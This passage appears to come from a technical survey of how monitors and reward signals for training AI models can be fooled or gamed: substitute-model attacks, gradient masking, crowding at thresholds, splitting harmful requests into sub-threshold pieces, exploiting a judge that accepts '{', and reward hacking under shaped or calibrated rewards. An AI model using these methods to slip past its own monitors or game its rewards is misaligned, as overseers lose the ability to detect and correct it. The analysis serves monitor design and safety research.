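An attacker who can't use a classifier's gradient can use the gradient of a substitute model instead. Papernot and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, on a classifier of handwritten digits that returned only labels. They wrote 100 digits by hand and created variations until they had 6,400 images, which the classifier labeled. They then trained a substitute network on these labels and used its gradient to alter test images. The substitute recognized only 67% of ordinary test digits, but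 the original classifier misclassified up to 79% of the altered images. When they started with 150 images from a standard collection instead, this figure rose to 84%.

The substitute-model attack works because different models often make the same mistakes. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that this attack can defeat any defense that hides gradients without correcting the model's wrong predictions. Substitutes also help attackers who already receive scores or verdicts. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attack methods, the best method for each type of feedback used a substitute model to guide its queries.

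An attacker can also get around masking by approximating the missing gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all presented by their designers as robust even against attackers who had the model's weights. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and the researchers chose each attack according to what made the gradients unusable.

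- Some defenses included a step with no useful derivative. The attack ran the real step forward, but used the derivative of a similar smooth function on the way back. Using the smooth function in both directions worked far less well or failed completely.
- Some defenses altered the input at random, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. The attack averaged the gradient over many random alterations.
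- Others passed the input through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The attack searched over a different set of variables for which the gradient stayed usable.

These attacks reduced the accuracy of six defenses to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh to 55%. For defenses that could also include extra training on adversarial examples, the figures are for the defense alone. A monitor's threshold is also a step with no useful derivative, and an attacker with the weights can skip it.

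Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defense is masking its gradient instead of being robust. One sign is that attacks without the gradient do better than attacks with it. An attacker who has the weights could always ignore them, so having them shouldn't make the best attack weaker. Other signs are that random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and that allowing larger changes to the input doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

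*Square Attack* reports that an attack following the true gradient from 100 random starting points left one digit classifier with 36.0% accuracy. A single run of the score-only attack left it with 2.4%. The gradient attack alone would have made the classifier look moderately robust.

Adversarial training, by contrast, tries to remove the classifier's errors by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested both approaches on handwritten digits, giving their verdict-only attack 50,000 queries and allowing a change of 0.3 per pixel. The attack succeeded on 99% of images against defensive distillation and on 11% against adversarial training. Because the attack doesn't use the gradient, hiding it through defensive distillation gave little protection, while correcting the classifier's verdicts gave much more.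 Adversarial training still leaves some errors, and Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack on color photographs.

A monitor that reports only verdicts is similar to the distilled classifier. Withholding the score can slow an attacker down, but it doesn't change which harmful inputs the monitor passes.

### Counting what answers can reveal

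The theoretical case for coarse feedback is stronger when the danger is overfitting to a limited sample. Suppose the organizer of a competition keeps n labeled cases secret and reports how well each submitted model does on them. Entrants use these results to adjust their later models. A model can then become fitted to the secret cases and score higher on them than it would on new ones.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the length of the answers limits this effect.

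1. If each answer has b bits, k answers can form at most 2^(bk) different transcripts.
2. Fix the entrant's strategy, including any random choices. The transcript then determines the final model, so there are at most 2^(bk) possible final models. None of them depends on the secret cases except through the choice of transcript.
3. For any one of these models, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its accuracy on n random cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε. The limit is 2 · exp(−2nε²).
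4. The probability that this happens for at least one of the possible models is at most 2^(bk) times as large. Setting this product equal to d and solving for ε gives

ε = √((bk · ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − d, the final model's measured accuracy is within ε of its true accuracy. The table uses 10,000 secret cases, 100 answers and d = 0.05. Its first row applies the same inequality to models that don't depend on any answers.

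| Feedback | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 100 models chosen in advance | 0.02 |
| 100 answers of 1 bit | 0.06 |
| 100 answers of 10 bits | 0.19 |

The limit depends only on the total number of bits, so it is the same for 1,000 one-bit answers as for 100 ten-bit ones. Coarser answers therefore help only if the entrant can't make up for them by asking more often. At about 7,200 bits the limit reaches 0.5, which makes it useless for a task where guessing is right half the time.

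A simple attack shows that the limit for one-bit answers is fairly tight. Suppose the correct answers to 10,000 yes/no questions are coin flips, so no model can truly do better than 50%. An entrant submits 100 sheets of random answers, learns only whether each sheet is right more than half the time, and reverses every answer on the sheets that were not. Each sheet is now right on about 50.4% of the questions. A majority vote of the sheets gets about 53.2%, although it would still get 50% on new questions. This gain of 0.032 is about half the limit of 0.06.

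With ten-bit answers, the entrant can give more weight to the sheets that scored furthest from 50%. This raises the result only to about 54.0%, far less than the limit of 0.19 permits. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, so finer answers may reveal less than their length allows.

### The Ladder and Thresholdout

An organizer can also reduce the number of possible transcripts by not reporting a new score for most submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to run a competition leaderboard like this. The organizer chooses a step size, such as 0.02. If a new submission beats the best reported accuracy by more than one step, the leaderboard shows its accuracy, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the leaderboard doesn't change.

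This defeats the attack with random sheets. The first sheet normally sets the leaderboard score at about 50%. With 10,000 questions, the accuracy of a random sheet has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so another sheet would have to be about four standard deviations above average to change the score. The entrant will almost certainly see no change in 100 submissions and so won't learn which sheets to reverse.

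Counting transcripts gives a more general guarantee. With a step of 0.02, the leaderboard has 51 possible values and can only rise, so 10,000 submissions can produce about e³¹² transcripts. The formula then gives a largest error of 0.13. A separate pass/fail answer to each submission would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ transcripts and an error of 0.59. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the leaderboard's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which depends on the number of submissions k only through its logarithm.

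Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, gives an analyst a training set and keeps a second set hidden. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, the method computes it on both sets.

- If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, the method returns the training-set average. The analyst could have computed this already, so the answer reveals only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
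- If they differ by more, the method returns the hidden-set average with some random noise added. Each answer of this kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and the method stops when the budget runs out.

The method also adds noise to the threshold, which makes each answer nearly independent of any single hidden case. Dwork and colleagues derive their guarantee from this property, known as differential privacy. The method's benefit is easiest to see if we ignore the noise and count transcripts. Suppose an analyst asks 10,000 questions and at most ten of the answers come from the hidden set, each 10 bits long. With 10,000 hidden cases, the counting formula then gives an error of 0.09. An analyst who mostly avoids overfitting can ask many questions, because only the answers that correct a mistake add much to the error.

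### Why the bound doesn't cover a systematic flaw

These guarantees concern the difference between a sample and the wider set of cases from which it came. They assume that the grading itself is correct. If a flawed judge does the grading, the measured result can be wrong in another way. Let v̂ be the share of answers that the judge accepts in the sample, v the share it would accept over all cases, and q the share that are truly correct. Then

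v̂ − q = (v̂ − v) + (v − q).

The counting argument limits the error from overfitting to the sample, v̂ − v, but not the judge's systematic error, v − q.

The judge that accepted a lone "{" as the answer to 84.7% of math problems is an example. Suppose someone submits "{" for each of 10,000 randomly chosen problems and the judge accepts it at that rate. For a single submission chosen in advance, the formula gives an error of 0.014 with 95% confidence, so the judge would accept "{" on about 83% to 86% of all such problems. This is an accurate measure of how often the judge accepts "{", even though "{" is always wrong. A single bit indicating that the judge accepted more than half of the answers would be enough to reveal the exploit.

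Adversarial examples don't depend on overfitting to a sample either, because the classifier is a fixed function and an image that fools it once will fool it again. The 39 verdicts in a typical attack by Liu and colleagues carry at most 39 bits if each shows only whether the image fooled the classifier. That few bits would barely affect an average over 10,000 cases, but they are enough to find one image that the classifier gets wrong.

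A developer who compares many versions of a monitor on one hidden test set can use the Ladder or Thresholdout to avoid picking a version that only suits that set. New test cases with correct labels would also expose this overfitting. But when the flaw is in the judge, grading new cases with the same judge repeats the error. For example, a policy that has learned to fool the judge by writing "{" will score just as well on problems it has never seen.

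## Behavior at the edge of a threshold

A threshold can cause trouble even if the monitor's score is perfectly accurate. The optimizer has no errors to exploit, but it can still respond to where the threshold is. Suppose the score measures how much harm an act does, and the operator penalizes every act that scores above the threshold.

### Four problems with a sharp line

One problem is crowding, where behavior collects at the threshold. If more severe acts bring more benefit, the most beneficial act that avoids the penalty is exactly at the threshold. A chatbot that loses reward for answers scoring above 0.5 for dangerous detail may learn to give as much of that detail as it can without scoring above 0.5.

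A fixed penalty also gives an optimizer no reason for restraint once it has crossed the threshold. Suppose a coding agent can finish its task only by editing a protected file, and the penalty is the same however many protected files it edits. If the agent accepts the penalty for editing one, it can edit fifty more without any further penalty.

Near the threshold, a tiny change in the input can change the decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. Two prompts asked for the same currents, wire lengths and resistances for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance.

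An optimizer can also split a harmful act into many small ones that each score below the threshold. For example, an attacker who wants a working cyberattack can request one innocent-looking piece at a time, and a monitor that scores each request separately may pass them all.

### A model of severity and penalties

Suppose an agent chooses the severity x of an act and gains 6x − x²/2 from it. Without a monitor, the agent chooses x = 6, where the gain peaks at 18. Now add a monitor that measures x exactly and has a threshold of 2.

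| Penalty | Severity chosen | Gain | Penalty paid | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 if x is above 2 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 if x is above 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3x | 3 | 13.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 5x | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

With a fixed penalty of 5 for crossing the threshold at 2, the agent gets 13 by going to 6 and 10 by stopping at 2, so it goes to 6. With a penalty of 10, going to 6 leaves only 8, so the agent stops at 2. The choice switches at a penalty of 8, and no fixed penalty makes the agent choose a severity between 2 and 6. A penalty of kx, where x is the severity, lowers the gain from each extra unit of severity by k, so the agent chooses 6 − k.

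When agents differ in how much they gain from severity, a sharp threshold makes cases cluster at the line and leaves a gap just above it. Suppose an agent gains ax − x²/2 from severity x, so that without a monitor it would choose x = a, and suppose that crossing a threshold at x = 2 brings a fixed penalty F. If a is above 2, stopping at the threshold gives 2a − 2, and ignoring it gives a²/2 − F. The agent therefore stops if a is at most 2 + √(2F). With F = 5, agents that would have chosen a severity between 2 and 5.16 all choose 2, those above 5.16 carry on as before, and none choose a severity in between.

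In the same model, if the gain depends on total severity, an optimizer can split one act of severity 6 into three of severity 2 and get the full gain of 18 without any penalty. Under a proportional penalty, splitting doesn't help, because three acts of severity 2 bring the same total penalty as one of severity 6. A penalty that rises faster than severity makes splitting worthwhile again. With a penalty of x², one act of severity 6 brings a penalty of 36, while three of severity 2 bring a total of 12.

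### Adding noise to the score

Now suppose the score is x plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The monitor flags the act with probability Φ((x − 2)/σ), so the expected penalty is F times that. The table shows what the original agent (a = 6) would choose.

| Noise σ | Severity chosen, F = 10 | Severity chosen, F = 20 | Share flagged, F = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
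| 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.22 | 6% |
| 1 | 6 | 1.03 | 17% |

Noise makes agents cluster further below the threshold, because the monitor would flag half of all acts at exactly 2. But it also weakens deterrence. With σ = 0.5 and a penalty of 10, false alarms reduce the best payoff available near the threshold to 6.3, so an agent does better by choosing a severity of 6, which leaves it with 8 after the penalty. A penalty of 20 prevents this, but it also affects agents that were never close to the threshold. An agent that would have chosen a severity of 1 lowers it to 0.63 to avoid false alarms.

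Moving the threshold at random for each case would affect the agent in the same way as noise in the score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that randomness can make classifiers more accurate when their subjects adapt to them. However, it proves that in many natural cases a randomized rule that beats the best fixed rule isn't stable, because the operator would do better to depart from it. The paper therefore recommends giving the classifier noisy information, which commits the operator in advance.

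### Crowding among people

Researchers have measured crowding in several settings where people face a sharp line. One is academic publishing, where journals prefer statistically significant results. By convention, these are results with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.

In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) examined 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and a bump just below 0.05. The missing tests amounted to 10–20% of those that narrowly reached significance. A preference for publishing significant results can't fully explain this pattern, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that researchers chose analyses that brought their p-values below 0.05.

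According to a summary from the labor economics institute IZA, randomized trials showed no sign of the pattern, while making data and code available was not associated with much less of it. Trials may not show the pattern because they leave researchers fewer choices of analysis. The method rests on debatable assumptions about what the distribution would otherwise look like, but Gorajek and Malin (2021), in *Comment on "Star Wars"*, checked those assumptions against new data and supported the original conclusions.

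Sales targets affect when people do their work. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. She may delay sales to get a head start on the next month's bonus if she has already reached the target, or if she is far short of it near the end of the month. Holmström cites Oyer (1998) as evidence that such gaming is common. Oyer found that manufacturers sell the most late in their fiscal year and the least early in it, even after allowing for the calendar business cycle. This fits the incentive, but company totals don't show what individual salespeople did.

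Taxes are the clearest case because the size of the penalty is known. Economists call a jump in the total tax owed a "notch". Suppose the tax rate on all income rises from 5% to 10% once income passes 100. Someone who earns 100 keeps 95, while someone who earns 101 keeps 90.9 and would have to earn about 105.6 to keep 95. Anyone who earns more than 100 but less than about 105.6 would keep more by earning 100.

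In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied notches of this kind in Pakistan's income tax. They found taxpayers crowded just below the cutoffs and missing above them, as in the severity model. But many people stayed in ranges where they would have been better off earning less. About 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed in those ranges did not respond to the notch. Without such inertia, crowding would have been 10 times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. Waseem notes in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* that these costly choices slowly became rarer.

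The notches themselves caused the crowding. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), examined a 2008 reform that let wage earners avoid the notches by choosing a schedule that changed only the rate on additional income at each cutoff. The crowding and the gaps at the old notches disappeared. The new cutoffs sometimes produced a little crowding, but it wasn't statistically significant.

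### Marginal deterrence and linear pay

Economists have long argued that penalties should rise with the severity of the offense. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, explains this by marginal deterrence, the idea that a person who has decided to break the law should still have something to lose by committing a worse offense. If the punishment for stealing $5 is the loss of a hand, a thief might as well steal $5,000.

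Stigler treats the expected punishment as roughly the punishment times the probability of receiving it, so a fixed punishment can still provide marginal deterrence if larger offenses are more likely to lead to conviction. In the noisy severity model, the chance of a flag rises with severity near the line, but if σ is 0.5, it is almost 100% well before x reaches 6. Stigler also observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the benefit of staying innocent. False alarms have this effect in the noisy model when they push the agent to x = 6.

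One argument for sharp lines comes from the theory of employment contracts. Holmström describes an example from the economist James Mirrlees in which a worker's result is effort plus normally distributed luck. Mirrlees showed that the employer can come as close as desired to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage and severely punishing results below a very low cutoff.

This works because extremely bad results are strong evidence of low effort. Suppose results average 1 with high effort and 0 with low effort, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. A result of −3 is 33 times as likely with low effort as with high effort. If the employer punishes only results below −3, a hard worker is punished about three times in 100,000 attempts. But the punishment has to be about 760 times as bad for the worker as the extra effort, because a lazy worker is punished only once in 741 attempts.

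Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic because it assumes that the worker controls only the average result. A worker who can track her results and adjust, like the salesperson with a monthly target, can game the cutoff. Under linear pay, every sale earns her the same amount, so she gains nothing by moving sales between months.

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) proves that linear pay is optimal in a model where the worker keeps adjusting over time. The proof requires that the worker's dislike of risk not depend on wealth. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the result partly to the worker's many available strategies, which make it possible to exploit complicated nonlinear rules.

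The best linear rate depends on how well the employer can measure performance. When each unit of output is worth 1 to the employer, the worker's share of it should be

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If r and c″ are both 1, raising the variance from 1 to 4 lowers the best share from 0.5 to 0.2.

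Even under linear pay, a higher rate encourages manipulation as well as real work if a worker can use either to raise the measured result. Holmström's example is the bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) finds a related problem with pass marks. In its model, agents take the same test repeatedly and can either improve or cheat, which is easier. When the pass mark is low, their best strategy can be to improve too little and cheat to cover the rest.

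### How far this carries over to trained models

Training reinforces behavior that earns reward, so a policy can respond to a threshold without understanding it. Wong and colleagues trained models against simulated noisy monitors, and the models' behavior was consistent with the expected rewards of hacking and honesty. This supports the basic assumption of the severity model. But each hack in that experiment either succeeded or failed, so the result doesn't show whether a policy's hacks would cluster at a severity threshold.

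A policy also can't choose a severity exactly, because its outputs vary. If their severity has average m and standard deviation σ, the monitor flags them as often as it would flag acts of severity exactly m under noise of the same size. The noise table therefore also gives the best average severity for a policy with a fixed spread. This average is farther from the threshold when the policy's outputs vary widely, and it can move closer if the policy becomes more consistent during training.

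Training can get stuck in ways that the calculating agent can't. With a fixed penalty of 5, outputs with a severity between 2 and 3.55 get less reward than stopping at 2. A policy that starts below the line and never produces anything above 3.55 won't discover that going to 6 gets more. The same limitation can make a heavy penalty fail. With a penalty of 10, stopping at 2 gets the most reward. But if a policy's outputs all lie between 3 and 5, the monitor flags all of them and the more severe ones still get more reward, so training pushes the policy toward 6. A penalty of 5x would push it down from any starting point above 1.

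Mirrlees' scheme is a poor guide for training for a similar reason. A run that samples 256 outputs per step would encounter the punishment in the example only about once every three steps, even if the policy always made a low effort. The formula for linear pay doesn't transfer directly either. Because workers dislike risk, it lowers the rate when measurement is noisy, but policy-gradient training maximizes average reward regardless of risk. The arguments about gaming and manipulation don't depend on risk, so they should transfer better.

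Language models already work with statistical significance, a threshold that people game. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses of social science data, the one that best supported a hypothesis. In one run, one agent loosened its significance threshold and relied on a result with a p-value of 0.10. The other kept its thresholds but planned to count either of two results as support in 5 of 20 plans, instead of 1. The numbers are small and the agents were following an instruction, so these results don't show what training would produce.

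*Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that coding agents can be cautious on their own about selective reporting, but this caution gives no statistical guarantee. It proposes rerunning the agent on parts of the data to estimate how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on getting a favorable result.

### From refusals to graded severity

OpenAI replaced a sharp line with a graded score in its safety training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Earlier models had learned to comply fully or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. That approach works badly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, as the two pyrogen prompts show. The new method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion, scores the answer instead of classifying the request.

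In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer receives the reward

r = h · s.

The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering safer alternatives.

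The following made-up example compares this reward with a version that rounds s to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5.

| Answer | h | s | Graded reward | Thresholded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| General guidance with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same with some borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

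The borderline answer earns the most under the threshold, which is the crowding problem, while general guidance earns the most under the graded score. But the graded score also lets greater helpfulness make up for lower safety. If the borderline detail raised helpfulness to 0.9, the borderline answer would earn 0.63, more than general guidance. And because every severe violation gets a safety score of 0, the reward doesn't deter the worst ones any more than the others.

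Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training, safe-completion made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It also made safe answers to malicious requests more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

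The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models from the controlled experiment on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, in the controlled experiment, safe-completion slightly increased unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor.

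These results favor the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the graded safety score. Safe-completion also scores the answer instead of the request and rewards useful alternatives to a refusal. In the made-up example, a threshold that accepted only s = 1 would also have favored general guidance. Separating the effects would require training a model with the same helpfulness reward and a yes/no safety score.

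### The case for sharp lines

A sharp threshold is easy to verify when it concerns a definite act. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains agents with a program that checks each tool call against a written policy. A run counts as acceptable only if it completes the task and the program would deny none of its calls. Anyone with the policy and a record of the run can repeat the check, whereas two judges may reasonably disagree about whether a violation's severity is 0.3 or 0.4.

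Such a rule also prevents success at the task from making up for a violation. The corresponding numerical reward in the same paper is u − λv, where u is 1 if the task succeeds, v is the number of forbidden calls and λ is the penalty for each. With λ = 0.5, a run that succeeds with one forbidden call earns 0.5, which is more than the 0 for a run that fails without any. The yes/no rule rejects both runs, and the developer doesn't have to choose λ. A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee that success can't offset a violation. In the severity model, for example, the agent crosses the line despite the penalty of 5. The line acts as a firm limit only if the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by crossing it, or if a system blocks the act.

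A threshold also avoids penalizing harmless behavior if the score is accurate. To bring the agent with a = 6 down to a severity of 2, a proportional penalty has to be 4 per unit of severity. The agent then loses 8 of its gain of 10, even though its act is within the limit. An agent that would have chosen 2 anyway now does nothing, because its first unit of severity brings in at most 2 and carries a penalty of 4. A threshold at 2, with a penalty of 10 for crossing it, holds the first agent to the same severity and leaves the second unaffected. The collapse into trivial programs under a heavy graded penalty was an extreme case of penalizing harmless behavior in this way.

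Holmström makes a related argument for firm rules where performance is hard to measure. Poor measurement calls for weak financial incentives, and an employee with weak incentives spends too much time on private activities. The employer then has more reason to forbid some of those activities, for example by requiring people to work in the office. Similarly, a developer with an unreliable severity score might do better to forbid certain acts than to penalize them according to that score.

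Sharp thresholds therefore suit acts that an agent either does or doesn't do, such as opening a forbidden file. The agent can't stay just below the threshold, although it may look for another route to the same result. Graded scores suit quantities such as the amount of dangerous detail in an answer, where any cutoff is partly arbitrary.

Developers can combine the two. Yuan and colleagues still want the model to refuse when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the requested information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also keeps the line between answering and refusing, but steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

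## Designs between a full score and a bare verdict

A developer can change a score before using it in training, randomize the threshold, use the monitor only to prepare training data, or keep the full score for the overseer and use only the verdict in training. Researchers have tested most of these designs, but have rarely compared them with the full score and the bare verdict from the same monitor.

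### Rewards that level off

A reward model's score has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after quality has stopped improving. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, put a ceiling on the reward by comparing each answer with one that the original model wrote for the same prompt. If r is the score of the new answer and r_ref the score of the original model's answer, the reward is

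R = σ(r − r_ref).

In the Bradley–Terry model, R is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the other one. Early in training the two answers score about the same, so R is near 0.5, where it changes fastest with the score. As the new answer's score rises, R levels off toward 1.

Fu and colleagues compared several curves of this kind, with and without subtracting r_ref. Results were consistently better with the subtraction, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. They also tried a curve that rises late, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is r − r_ref.

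| x | Standard curve, reward | Standard curve, slope | Late-rising curve, reward | Late-rising curve, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.007 |

With the late-rising curve, the policy improved slowly at first and later began reward hacking. This curve is close to a verdict with a threshold at x = 3, and the position of that threshold may explain the hacking. Fu and colleagues found that R matched an outside judge's preferences only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to x = 1.4, so the curve is steepest where the reward model is already unreliable.

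The main experiments used PPO, a policy-gradient method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. After one pass through the data, an outside judge compared each trained policy with the model it started from, adjusting for length. The policy trained on the raw score won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on R won 70.8%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average also imposes a ceiling, but it gave a win rate of 0%, probably because the limits rose along with the scores.

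The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with R. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better. They think the method helps mainly by making the critic's task easier, which would explain the smaller benefit. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If three answers have x = 4, 5 and 6, their rewards are 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which are almost equal, but GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.36, +0.36 and +1.00. The raw scores would have given −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the division restores most of the pressure that the curve removed.

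Anyone who receives R precisely can recover r − r_ref, so the curve doesn't hide the score. It doesn't correct the score's errors either. An answer that the reward model overrates still gets the higher reward, and the curve only limits how much higher. In the gibberish experiment on Skywork V2, good answers scored 17.48 on average and one set of gibberish scored 33.64. With a good answer as the reference, R is 0.5 for another good answer and almost 1 for the gibberish.

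That limit makes a KL penalty more effective. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty raises the ratio of gibberish to good answers by a factor of at most e⁵ (about 150), compared with about e¹⁶² for the raw scores. But Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main runs, which would allow a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the protection they saw probably came from weaker updates at high scores. The win rate held steady over two passes through the data, but a long enough run might still exploit the errors.

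### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a calibrated judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward for solving math problems. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that chooses between options, and it is not given the reference answer.

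1. Ask the judge whether the final answer is correct, and read the probability p of "correct" from the output layer. The judge writes no text.
2. Ask again with the two options in reverse order, and average the results.
3. Convert p to the reward σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b). Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then kept them fixed. A p of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

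They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each of four rewards and tested it on 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | – | 72.2% |
| coin flip | 0 or 1 | 72.8% |
| ordinary token probabilities from the same base model | 0 to 1 | 75.5% |
| calibrated judge | 0 to 1 | 76.8% |
| answer key | 0 or 1 | 76.9% |

The coin flip gives a floor, which is how much training improves the model when the reward is unrelated to correctness. The calibrated judge almost reached the ceiling set by the answer key, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.75 to +1.50 points. The judge's lead over ordinary token probabilities was within the noise, and each result comes from a single run.

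These results show that a fine-grained score from a good judge can train a policy about as well as perfect yes/no verdicts. No run thresholded the judge's probability, so the results don't show that the score is better than a verdict from the same judge.

The judge's calibration carried over to the policy's own answers. Over 25,600 training samples, the judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for ordinary token probabilities. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But the run was short, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy.

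Calibration also depends on the policy's mix of answers. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.8 to two kinds of answer. Three quarters of the answers are plain, and 90% of those are correct. The other quarter contain elaborate justifications, and 50% of those are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the judge is calibrated. If the policy switches entirely to elaborate justifications, the judge still gives 0.8, but only half the answers are correct. The reward would not discourage the switch, because both kinds score the same.

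Changing the problems had a similar but milder effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on problems that the model usually failed, and added partial credit for correct steps. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. The trained policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, but this difference is also within the noise.

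On those problems, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 on the judge's probability would have accepted 65% of correct answers and about 10% of wrong ones. This would have widened the average gap from 0.32 to about 0.55, though individual verdicts would have been noisier. A policy trained on those verdicts would be a useful comparison.

The judge was also overconfident about code, which it read but did not run. Only 74% of the programs it initially rated above 0.9 were correct. Refitting a and b on 100 labeled programs reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

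### Random thresholds

A monitor can return only yes/no verdicts and still give the optimizer a graded penalty on average. Suppose it draws a new threshold T for each output from a distribution with cumulative function F, so that F(s) is the probability that T is below s. An output with score s gets a flag when T is below s. If each flag costs c, the expected penalty is

c · P(T < s) = c · F(s).

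If T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then F(s) = s and the expected penalty is cs, the same as a graded penalty. Other distributions give other curves, including one that rises fast and then levels off.

The average REINFORCE gradient is therefore the same as with the graded penalty c · F(s). With GRPO the match is only approximate, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The individual penalties are noisier, with an added variance of c²F(s)(1 − F(s)). With a uniform threshold and c = 3, an output that scores 0.5 receives a penalty of either 0 or 3 instead of always 1.5.

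Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used random thresholds in a related setting. They tried to train a model to answer a question only if its chance of being correct was above a threshold t. For each training question, they drew t at random and told the model its value. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t). The trained model barely responded to t and declined to answer too often, even at t = 0.

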